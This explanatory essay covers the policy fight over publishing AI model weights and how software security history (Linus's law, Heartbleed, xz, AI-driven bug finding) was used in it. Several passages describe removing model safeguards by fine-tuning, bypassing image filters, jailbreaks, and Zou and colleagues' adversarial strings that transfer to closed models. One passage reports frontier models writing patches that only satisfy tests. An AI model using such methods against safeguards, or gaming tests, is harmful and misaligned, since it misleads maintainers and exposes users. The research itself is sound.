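# How the Open-Weights Debate Used the History of Software Security

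## What was argued over when AI companies began publishing model weights?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, puts them through a fixed series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and turns the result back into text. To train the model, the developer starts with arbitrary weights, feeds in a huge number of examples, and after each batch shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, had up to 1.5 billion weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion, which still fits on a single hard drive.

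Anyone who has the file of weights needs only a fairly simple program to run the model. Many leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to the model through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Other developers publish their weights. A model has open weights if anyone may download them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and training code.

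From 2023 to 2025, governments, above all the US government, considered whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Much of the argument drew on an older one, in which programmers, companies and officials had disagreed for decades over whether secrecy or openness makes software safer. People on both sides of the weights question used that history as evidence.

### What a download allows

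Someone who has downloaded a model can run it on their own machine or on rented ones without sending data to the developer. This matters to hospitals and banks with records they cannot send to an outside company. Researchers can also study the model more closely than one behind a website, because they can watch the intermediate values as it computes and keep one version for as long as an experiment needs it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, point out that the makers of closed models regularly retire them, which makes it hard for other scientists to repeat published work.

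Users can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which alters its weights so that it behaves differently. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of retraining a general model on Stephen Sondheim's musicals until it writes lyrics in his style. Customizing a model this way typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch, according to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department.

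Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, the training or filters a developer uses to try to make a model refuse harmful requests. Nobel and colleagues mention "badLlama", a Llama variant with none of the original's safeguards, and say a determined person can remove such safeguards for less than $200. If the safeguard is a separate filter, the user can leave it out. After Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, users easily got around its filter against sexual imagery, and fake pornography of real people soon spread across the internet.

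Closed models are vulnerable to this too. People use cleverly worded prompts, or "jailbreaks", to get forbidden answers from them, and researchers have undone safeguards through the fine-tuning APIs that some developers offer. But a developer who runs the model on its own servers can watch for such attempts and close the accounts responsible.

A published model is also easy to copy. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Once weights are published, the developer cannot see what people do with them and has little hope of enforcing its license against those who ignore it. It can ask a distribution site such as Hugging Face to remove the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and share them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore call release irreversible. NTIA, which opposed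 immediate restrictions, did not dispute this.

Developers lose less control over large models. NTIA observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so a takedown request is more likely to work. Companies that specialize in hosting models also know which ones they serve, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with them, but developers have no comparable options for a small model running on a laptop.

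### Open weights and open source software

Meta calls its Llama models open source. In software, the settled meaning of that term is human-readable code published under a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the ten-clause definition that people use to judge such licenses, and Nobel and colleagues compared the terms of Llama 3.2 with it.

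Meta's license meets several clauses of the open source definition but fails others. Licensees may redistribute the model, its parts and whatever they derive from it. However, a company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission to use it, although the definition rules out discrimination between licensees. Meta also forbids some uses, which the definition does not allow, and some terms change when a developer builds the model into a product. Meta could fix most of these conflicts by redrafting the license.

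The training data is a harder matter. Clause 2 of the definition requires source code in the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. For an ordinary program, that means the text the programmers wrote, not the machine code a compiler makes from it. Meta publishes Llama's weights without the training data, so outsiders can adjust the finished model but cannot retrain it from scratch or move it to a different architecture. Nobel and colleagues contrast this with Apple, which built Darwin, the operating system underneath macOS and iOS, on other people's open source code. An engineer outside Meta, however skilled, could not have built Llama 3 out of Llama 2 in the same way. In their account, withholding the data has mixed effects on safety. Outsiders who find a flaw are less likely to trace its cause, but malicious users also have less to build on.

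In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI. To meet it, a developer must release the weights, the complete code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer does not have to release data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, but must describe it in detail.

Few well-known models meet even this standard. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists the research models Pythia and OLMo among those that passed a trial of the definition, and Llama 2 and Mixtral among those that did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none provided the data information the definition requires. The phrase "open source AI", as politicians and companies commonly use it, therefore nearly always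 means only open weights.

### The dispute from 2019 to 2026

Worry about publishing language models is older than ChatGPT. In February 2019 OpenAI, concerned about mass-produced disinformation, held back the larger versions of GPT-2 and then released them in steps until November. It found no evidence of misuse during those months.

Politicians took up the question in 2023. Early that year Meta offered LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, to researchers who filled in a form and accepted a noncommercial license. Someone soon leaked the weights, making them available to anyone. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about how the company had handled the release. In July Meta released Llama 2 for general download and allowed commercial use. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce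 Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights.

NTIA ran that consultation in 2024. In July it reported that it lacked the evidence to justify restrictions, but it wanted the government to keep the option of restricting future models.

The Trump administration shifted the emphasis from monitoring risks to promoting use. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released that July, let developers choose between open and closed release but called on the government to create "a supportive environment for open models". The reasons were partly about foreign policy, since open models could become the world standard in some areas of business and research, and the administration wanted them to be American. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected because some officials thought China was already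 profiting from shared American knowledge.

That policy has largely held. In August 2026, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the administration's voluntary scheme for checking the cybersecurity risks of advanced models would exclude open-weight models. By November, the concern in Washington was more about whose models Americans were downloading. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, officials had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash to disclose their use of Chinese AI.

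### Open-weight models in late 2026

The best downloadable models are now some months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a composite index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

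Other measures mostly give wider gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its general index of capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, looked only at the skills that matter for attacking and defending computers and found a lag of more than half a year. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on tests with private data. The private figure may well be the fairer guide, because developers cannot train toward questions they have never seen. If the pattern continues, even a ten-month lag means that within a year anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as today's best public closed model and remove any safeguards it has.

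The publishers of open weights have changed too. Meta's Llama was the usual example of an open-weights model in 2023 and 2024. In August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. By Mozilla's count, Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

### The precedents from software

People who wanted companies to remain free to publish weights drew on three parts of software's history. Critics answered that weights differ from software because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, and because a malicious user has no reason to install a safer version.

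Linus's law is the writer and programmer Eric Raymond's maxim that with enough eyeballs all bugs are shallow, meaning that many readers of a program's code will soon find and fix its flaws. Companies and foundations with a stake in openness cited it most. Zuckerberg compared Llama to Linux, the open source operating system that runs most of the world's web servers, and argued that open models would be safer than closed ones, which was a stronger claim than he needed. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a meeting convened by Mozilla and Columbia University, included widespread scrutiny for bugs and security defects among the reasons to pursue openness. The maxim appeals to policymakers because, if it carries over to AI, they do not have to trade safety against competition.

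Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing it once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Security researchers brought it into the AI debate because they wanted similar reporting channels and legal protection for people who probe models. Those who favored slower releases could also use it, since it includes a period of secrecy. OpenAI had pointed to cybersecurity's long debate about responsible publication when it held back GPT-2. Officials already knew coordinated disclosure as a working compromise, and some government agencies took part in it.

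The crypto wars were the 1990s conflict over US controls on the export and design of strong encryption, which the government had long treated as a munition. The government dropped most of the export controls by 2000. Civil-liberties lawyers and open source developers cited the episode as a warning that a state cannot stop the spread of a file that people can copy, and that the attempt mainly harms its own industry. The warning had some influence in Washington, where officials had seen the policy fail and had heard American software companies complain for years about lost sales.

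## Has openness made software more secure?

Raymond set out Linus's law in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, an essay from the late 1990s about how Linus Torvalds ran the Linux project. Torvalds often released new versions to many users, who could read the code and send corrections. In Raymond's longer wording of the law, with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone".

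Microsoft's *Linus's Law aka "Many Eyes Make All Bugs Shallow"*, a post on the company's security blog, points out that this wording does not mention reading source code. Many of Raymond's "eyeballs" are users who run a program and report when it breaks. Closed software can have such users too. For example, more than a million people tried out one Windows update before its release. Microsoft had an obvious interest in the argument, but the post is right about the wording, and also right that permission to inspect code does not mean that anyone qualified does so.

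Raymond was also writing about bugs in general. Ordinary bugs annoy users, who report them, but a vulnerability, which is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, can remain in a program for years without causing problems for honest users. In a 2015 study of Chromium, the open source browser underneath Google Chrome, Felivel Camilo, Andrew Meneely and Meiyappan Nagappan examined 374,686 bugs and 703 vulnerabilities and found only a weak association between the two, according to the abstract in *Publications*, a list of Meneely's papers at the Rochester Institute of Technology. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the files with the most vulnerabilities.

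### An older principle about secrecy

People often treat Linus's law as a modern version of a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. All the secrecy should lie in the key, which an army can change if it leaks. The opposite approach, security by obscurity, relies on keeping the design secret.

Obscurity can protect a system for a long time and then fail suddenly. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Ross Anderson gives the example of the processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. For about 20 years, hardly anyone outside the payment industry looked at them. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

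Kerckhoffs's rule is about what a designer should assume the enemy knows. A designer can follow it and still keep the design secret, as intelligence agencies do with some of their own ciphers. Linus's law is a prediction about what happens after publication, and it holds only if enough capable people examine the code. Someone can therefore accept Kerckhoffs's rule and still doubt that publishing a program will get its flaws fixed.

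### Anderson's symmetry result

Opponents of open source quickly replied that attackers can read the code too. Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, examined whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), he concluded that under fairly ordinary assumptions it helps both equally.

He started from a model that engineers use for the reliability of large programs. Each bug has some rate ε at which random testing would trigger it, so the chance that it is still undiscovered after t hours of testing is e^(−εt). Testers hit the common bugs early and fix them, which leaves the rare ones. Adding up the bugs that remain gives, over a wide range of t, a failure rate E of about

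E ≈ K/t

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The formula fits a program with many more rare bugs than common ones, in which the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to 1/ε. Reliability then grows only in step with effort. If K is 1, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs about 10,000 hours of testing.

Suppose that withholding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. If this slowed only attackers, the rate at which they found bugs would drop to K/(λt). But if it also slowed the defenders' testing, their t hours would find only as many bugs as t/λ hours with the source code. The two λs cancel, and the rate is K/t again.

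Suppose λ is seven, meaning that finding a hole takes seven times as long without the source code, and a team tests a program for 10,000 hours. If both the team and an attacker have the source, the attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a hole. If neither has it, the team's testing is equivalent to about 1,430 hours with the source. Someone with the source could then find a remaining hole in about 1,430 hours, but the attacker, who lacks it, needs seven times as long, or about 10,000 hours again.

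A company that sells closed software lets its own staff see the source, so the handicap is not really equal. Anderson replied that outside testers soon outweigh the insiders. Even if access to the source makes one employee as effective as a hundred outsiders, fifty employees are equivalent to only 5,000 outsiders, and a popular product may have tens of thousands of testers before release. His argument works for Windows but is much less convincing for a specialized product with a few hundred customers.

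Anderson did not think that open and closed programs are equally secure in practice. He wanted to know which departures from the ideal case matter. The later version of the paper lists the assumptions behind that case: a program has enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent, people find them at random, and developers fix them as soon as someone finds them.

The assumption about fixing is the furthest from reality. Anderson cites an old study of IBM's mainframe software, which found that the company fixed bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Customers also put off installing patches that remove flaws, because a patch can break a working system. When he wrote, most network attacks used flaws that already had patches.

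Bugs are not independent either. When a researcher publishes a new type of attack, it may be much easier to search the Linux source for places where it works than to test Windows for them, which gives people attacking open software a head start. Defenders can also benefit from similarities between bugs by building tools that block a whole class of them.

People also don't search for bugs at random. Volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, and few will spend their weekends on the Linux driver for a smart card reader, but a hostile government might pay people to study it. However, programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which would give open software a lower K from the start.

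Anderson also found an advantage for attackers that exists whether or not the source is public. Suppose a program has a million bugs, each so rare that a tester would need a billion hours on average to hit it. An attacker needs only one of them, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is roughly one in a thousand. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded from this kind of reasoning that if flaws are that numerous and unrelated, announcing and fixing them could do net harm, because patched programs become barely safer while everyone who has not installed the patch becomes an easy target.

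### What researchers have measured

Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law in 2009 on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They used the project's records of who had changed each file. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the numbers behind this work. It covers 10,454 kernel files that 557 developers changed over 16 months. Using reports up to February 2010, Meneely found that 284 of the files needed a security fix after release. An average of five developers had changed each vulnerable file, compared with 2.2 for each of the others. Of the files changed by nine or more developers, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with about 3% of all files.

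A second study by Meneely and Williams, in 2010, added the PHP programming language and Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as files with fewer. In Raymond's favor, files that otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on were also more likely to have vulnerabilities, which fits the idea that people who never look at each other's work miss things.

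These correlations have several possible causes. Complicated files at the center of a program attract many developers and contain many mistakes. They also attract people hunting for vulnerabilities, so a closely watched file can have more known vulnerabilities than a neglected one that actually contains more. Meneely and Williams counted people who changed the code, while Raymond's "eyeballs" include people who only read or run it.

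In 2014, Meneely and seven colleagues measured the reading of code more directly by examining 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, in which other developers check a change before it goes in. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to turn out vulnerable, even after the researchers allowed for file size. This does not prove that extra reviewers do harm, because risky files may simply get more of them. RIT's list also reports that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously worked on fixing vulnerabilities, which suggests that a few trained reviewers are more useful than many untrained ones.

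Some evidence supports Raymond. Favato, Ishitani and colleagues studied projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, beginning with seven popular Java programs, and summed up their finding in the subtitle of *Linus's Law* as "More Eyes Fewer Flaws". But they studied programming flaws in general, and the Chromium comparison shows that such flaws are a poor guide to security.

How quickly vulnerabilities come to light is another test of the maxim. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimated the time between the change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it, for 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 well-known open source projects. The researchers checked their method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin people had already traced by hand. The average lifetime was about four years, and lifetimes roughly followed an exponential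 distribution, which implies that about 8% of vulnerabilities last more than ten years.

A flaw that sits in public for four years is hard to call "shallow", and the real figure may be longer because nobody can count the flaws that are still undiscovered. The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed also rose over time, mostly because the code was getting older. But vulnerable code did not last as long as other code, and in some projects the difference grew, which Alexopoulos and colleagues take as a possible sign of maturing software.

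Vulnerabilities lasted about two years in Chromium and about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library. Both are open source, so the license cannot explain the gap. Google pays a large staff to work on Chromium, while OpenSSL had almost no funding for most of its history. Chromium's code is also newer and changes faster, so money is probably only part of the reason.

All of these measurements come from open source projects. They show that openness does not reliably produce fast discovery of flaws, but they cannot show that the same programs would have been safer if closed. Anderson wanted someone to follow a program that had split into open and closed versions, which would have been a much better test.

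### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

The best-known argument over Linus's law was about OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011 it gained a "heartbeat" feature, which lets one computer check that a connection is still alive by sending a short message that the other computer sends back. The sender also states how long the message is, and OpenSSL didn't check that number against the message's actual length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and get back the byte followed by whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which could include passwords or the server's private encryption key.

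A core OpenSSL developer reviewed the change but did not notice the missing check. The feature shipped in March 2012, and the flaw, known as Heartbleed, became public in April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google had found it by reading the code, and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently while working on a testing tool.

Defenders of Linus's law can point out that outsiders found the flaw, that Mehta could find it because he had the source code, and that the fix took only a few lines. But a missing length check is a textbook error, and it went unreported for two years in one of the internet's most important libraries. Jim Zemlin, the head of the Linux Foundation, said of that year's big open source flaws that "the eyeballs weren't really looking". OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

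Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to log events. In 2013 the project accepted a feature that let a log message trigger a lookup on another server. Anyone who could get a line of text into the log, for instance through a chat box or a login form, could make the program fetch and run code from a server of their choice. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba's cloud security team reported the flaw privately in November 2021, and it became public on December 9.

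The dangerous behavior had been visible in Log4j's public code for eight years, as a feature that worked as its author intended. In 2016 two researchers described this type of attack on Java programs at Black Hat, a large security conference, but no one connected it to Log4j. The feature got attention only after the news broke. The project's volunteers published a fix within about a day, people examining the fix found more problems, and Log4j needed three more releases before the end of December.

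Publication did help companies see exactly what was wrong and build their own workarounds. But it did not show them where they were running Log4j, which was often several layers deep inside products they had bought. A US government review board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

Heartbleed and Log4Shell were mistakes, but the third case was an attack on the open source process. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts, probably part of the same operation, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on many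 Linux servers.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor in XZ Utils while investigating why remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. He published his findings on March 29, 2024, two days after the deadline for comments in NTIA's consultation on open weights, so people who filed on time could not have used the case.

Freund's discovery partly supports the case for openness. He could trace the problem through other people's code without asking a vendor for permission, and he found the backdoor about five weeks after its release, when it had reached mainly test versions of Linux. However, he was investigating a slow login, and nobody had spotted the backdoor by reading the code. Jia Tan had hidden the malicious code in what looked like damaged test files and put the instructions that activated it only in the packaged release, where few people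 look. Jia Tan was an outsider who gained the power to publish that release by volunteering. That would have been harder at a company, though companies sometimes hire spies without knowing it.

In each of these cases, too few people were paid to look after the code. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others to pledge several million dollars for neglected projects, which allowed OpenSSL to hire more developers. After Log4Shell, Google and Microsoft funded another program, Alpha-Omega. But XZ Utils still depended on a tired volunteer ten years after Heartbleed, because money tends to go to projects that have already failed. Dirk Hohndel, then chief open source officer at the software company VMware, argued in eSecurity Planet's *With So Many Eyeballs, Is Open Source Security Better?* (2018) that the "many eyeballs" maxim works only when multiple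 people actually review the code, and that getting enough qualified reviewers is one of the hardest problems for any software, open or closed.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

By 2026 AI models could review code. An April essay on the blog Open Source Security reported that people using language models on open source projects were finding vulnerabilities wherever they looked, in large projects and small ones. These results strongly suggest that public code had not been thoroughly inspected. The essay's conclusion that nobody had been reading the code goes a little too far, since people can read code and miss things, as OpenSSL's reviewer did.

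The same essay predicts that the trouble will come afterward, when maintainers, the people in charge of projects, have to handle the reports. For each real flaw, they must confirm the report, write and test a fix, prepare a warning and coordinate with the software's users. A maintainer already close to burnout who receives a thousand valid reports can work on nothing else, ignore them or quit, and the essay predicts that many will quit.

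Anthropic began the largest public test of this in April 2026. In Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, and also scanned more than 1,000 open source projects itself. Torvalds once told Raymond that finding a problem is harder than fixing it. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the reverse, with progress now depending on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the model found.

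By then the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in open source code and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and outside security firms had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and judged 1,587 to be real. The company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The gap widened over the following months. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been tracking Anthropic's public ledger of findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports his count from the November 2 update.

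| Status on November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| All candidate flaws | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – duplicates | 1,654 |
| – withdrawn | 419 |
| – not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| – marked as fixed | 217 |

About 0.6% of the candidate flaws have been fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 candidates and marked 15 more flaws as fixed in the eight weeks before the update.

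Those figures make the repair rate look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared them with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to the report. That is about 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic says it has reported. Neither figure includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and so has a reason to state its findings strongly. But even at 12%, most of the flaws reported to maintainers are still unpatched.

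Most candidates have not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates in October, of which staff and contractors had reviewed about 6,000. The new service lets maintainers ask for a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves the checking to people who were already short of time.

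The value of that checking varies. Anthropic counts as valid 94.2% of the findings that outside firms have examined, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Results were worse at curl, the widely used download tool that Daniel Stenberg runs. Of the 34 Anthropic reports the project has published, it rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Claude also tends to overrate the severity of what it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had graded. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

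Attackers have so far made little use of these discoveries. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks using two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the company oversold the danger. It could equally mean that private reporting is working and that defenders are getting to the flaws first.

The duplicates may be more informative. They rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, which Garrity attributes to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in the queue. Some could also be repeats within Anthropic's own results. But if Garrity is largely right, separate searchers often find the same flaws, and Rescorla's assumption of countless unrelated flaws is too pessimistic. Fixing those flaws would then take opportunities away from attackers, and leaving them unfixed would be more dangerous.

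AI that speeds up the search for flaws for everyone resembles Anderson's model, in which a factor common to attackers and defenders cancels out. But it cancels out only if defenders fix the flaws they find. Defenders gain nothing from a report that sits in a queue, while an attacker who finds the same flaw with a similar model can use it that day.

Projects with paid staff have coped much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its open source browser Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another of Anthropic's models on their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of the difference in speed to these companies fixing their own software, while open source fixes usually depend on volunteers. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic promised $100 million in credits for using its models and $4 million in donations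 for open source security, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but not for maintainers' living expenses.

AI could repair vulnerabilities too, but few of its patches succeeded in a 2026 test. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. The models often closed some routes and left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and deliberately difficult, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the success rate has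 probably improved. A maintainer who receives such a patch still has to understand the code well enough to tell whether it repairs the flaw or only passes the tests.

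## Can outsiders examine model weights as they examine source code?

People applied the lessons of open source software to AI within months of the LLaMA leak. In June 2023, Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2023), in *Are Open AI Models Safe?*, drew on a report from 2000 by a presidential advisory committee he had co-chaired. He had also run IBM's Linux program. The committee thought that open source code was less likely to contain hidden trap doors, because developers could examine it thoroughly, and that more programmers would look for bugs in it. Wladawsky-Berger felt that the AI debate was reopening questions that experience had since settled.

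But the committee was writing about supercomputer software, which a programmer can read line by line. Its reasoning applies to AI only if outsiders can examine weights in a comparable way.

### How advocates applied Linus's law to AI

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* was the best-known early statement of the case for openness. It came out in October 2023, as governments were preparing for the first international summit on AI safety, and more than 1,800 people signed it. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but held that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". They said they had seen this "time and time again" but gave no examples. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and senior people from the Linux Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties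 nonprofit. Meta, the Linux Foundation and CDT later made the argument at greater length.

Meta argued in its March 2024 comments to NTIA that open models "crowd-source" the search for flaws, while a closed developer has to rely on its own experts and may miss a flaw for a long time. As evidence, it listed Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown, and credited the open source community with finding and fixing all four.

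Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown are poor examples of open source code helping outsiders find flaws. Shellshock had been in Bash, a program on most Linux machines, for about 25 years before anyone reported it. Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in processors, whose makers keep the designs secret. Outside researchers at Google and several universities found them, which shows that skilled people can find deep flaws in a closed product.

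CDT (2024) made the case more carefully in its comments to NTIA. It quoted Linus's law and described open release as a way to recruit friendly hackers against hostile ones. It also argued that secrecy is a weak defense for anything attackers can probe repeatedly, such as a server on the internet. But it also noted that people cannot read weights directly, and that the problems they look for in a model are mostly harmful behavior rather than security holes in code. Users may also decline to install a repaired version. CDT concluded that "not all of the assumptions around security and open source may hold" for AI and asked for more research.

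Zuckerberg expressed less doubt that July in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. In the main passage, quoted in Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, he wrote that open models should be much safer because they are "more transparent and can be widely scrutinized", and that open source software had historically been more secure for the same reason. He made this claim only about unintentional harm, though he thought this covered most of what people fear from AI.

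The argument was still current in July 2026, when the Linux Foundation joined NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies in an alliance to build open tools for securing AI. The foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) says open models let a broad community "examine behavior", find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, but that openness alone does not guarantee trust. Its reference to behavior differs from Raymond's account, in which volunteers examined code.

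Advocates often failed to separate three claims that need different evidence: that outsiders will find flaws in a published model, that research on open models makes closed ones safer too, and that secrecy fails anyway because someone will leak or steal the weights. Meta made all three in its comments to NTIA. A reader could accept that open models are valuable for research and still doubt that anyone will inspect a particular model before a hospital starts using it.

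### What researchers can do with weights they cannot read

Once somebody has found a bug like Heartbleed, a programmer can point to the line where the check is missing. A file of weights contains billions of numbers, and hardly any of them means anything by itself. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied this point to Linus's law. Withers wrote that it is impractical to isolate particular bugs or backdoors in a large neural network, let alone to prove that the network will behave well in the real world. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, similarly said that open source works well for operating systems but that people cannot scrutinize AI in the same way.

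They are right about reading, but people who have the weights can run experiments that are impossible through a website. CDT uses the usual terms for these two levels of access. In a black-box audit, the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs, while in a white-box audit the tester also has the weights.

The main advantage of having the weights is being able to calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, much as developers do for changes to the weights during training. This calculation shows which words in a question most influenced the answer, or which changes to the question would push the model toward an answer it should refuse to give. A black-box tester has to find these words and changes by trial and error, and the results may change with small differences in wording.

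Researchers can also change a model's internal values while it runs. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues did this to find where an open GPT model stores facts, in research that CDT cites. They first gave the model the beginning of a sentence about the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and it completed the sentence correctly. Then they scrambled the numbers that represented the words "Space Needle", which made the model fail. They restored the original intermediate values at one place in the network at a time. When the model answered "Seattle" again, they had found a part of the network that carried the fact. They could then edit the weights so that the model named a different city.

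Examining model weights is closer to experimental biology than to reading code, and it is slow. In March 2025 Anthropic described a method for tracing the steps by which a model reaches an answer. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed several hours to understand the result, which captured only part of the computation. Anthropic had developed the method on its own closed models. In May it released tools for applying the method to open-weight models, so outsiders could do similar work, but only on models whose weights they had.

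Some parts of an AI system are ordinary code. The Linux Foundation points out that, besides a model, an AI agent needs a "harness", the software that determines what the model sees and what actions it can take. Programmers can read a harness, and Linus's law applies to it about as well as to any other program. But a company can publish its harness and keep its weights private, so this is an argument for opening the code around a model and at most a weak one for opening the weights.

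### Discoveries that carried over to closed models

Open models can help researchers find weaknesses in closed ones. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models, including Vicuna and Llama 2, to automate the search for strings of characters that make a model obey requests it would normally refuse. Many of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, though they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. Vicuna's makers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which may partly explain why the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models.

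Both sides cite this work. CDT treats it as a case of open models helping people audit closed ones. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) discusses it under malicious use, because it means that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. Both readings are correct. Whether the discovery did more good than harm depends on how quickly the closed developers could respond, which cannot be determined from the research itself.

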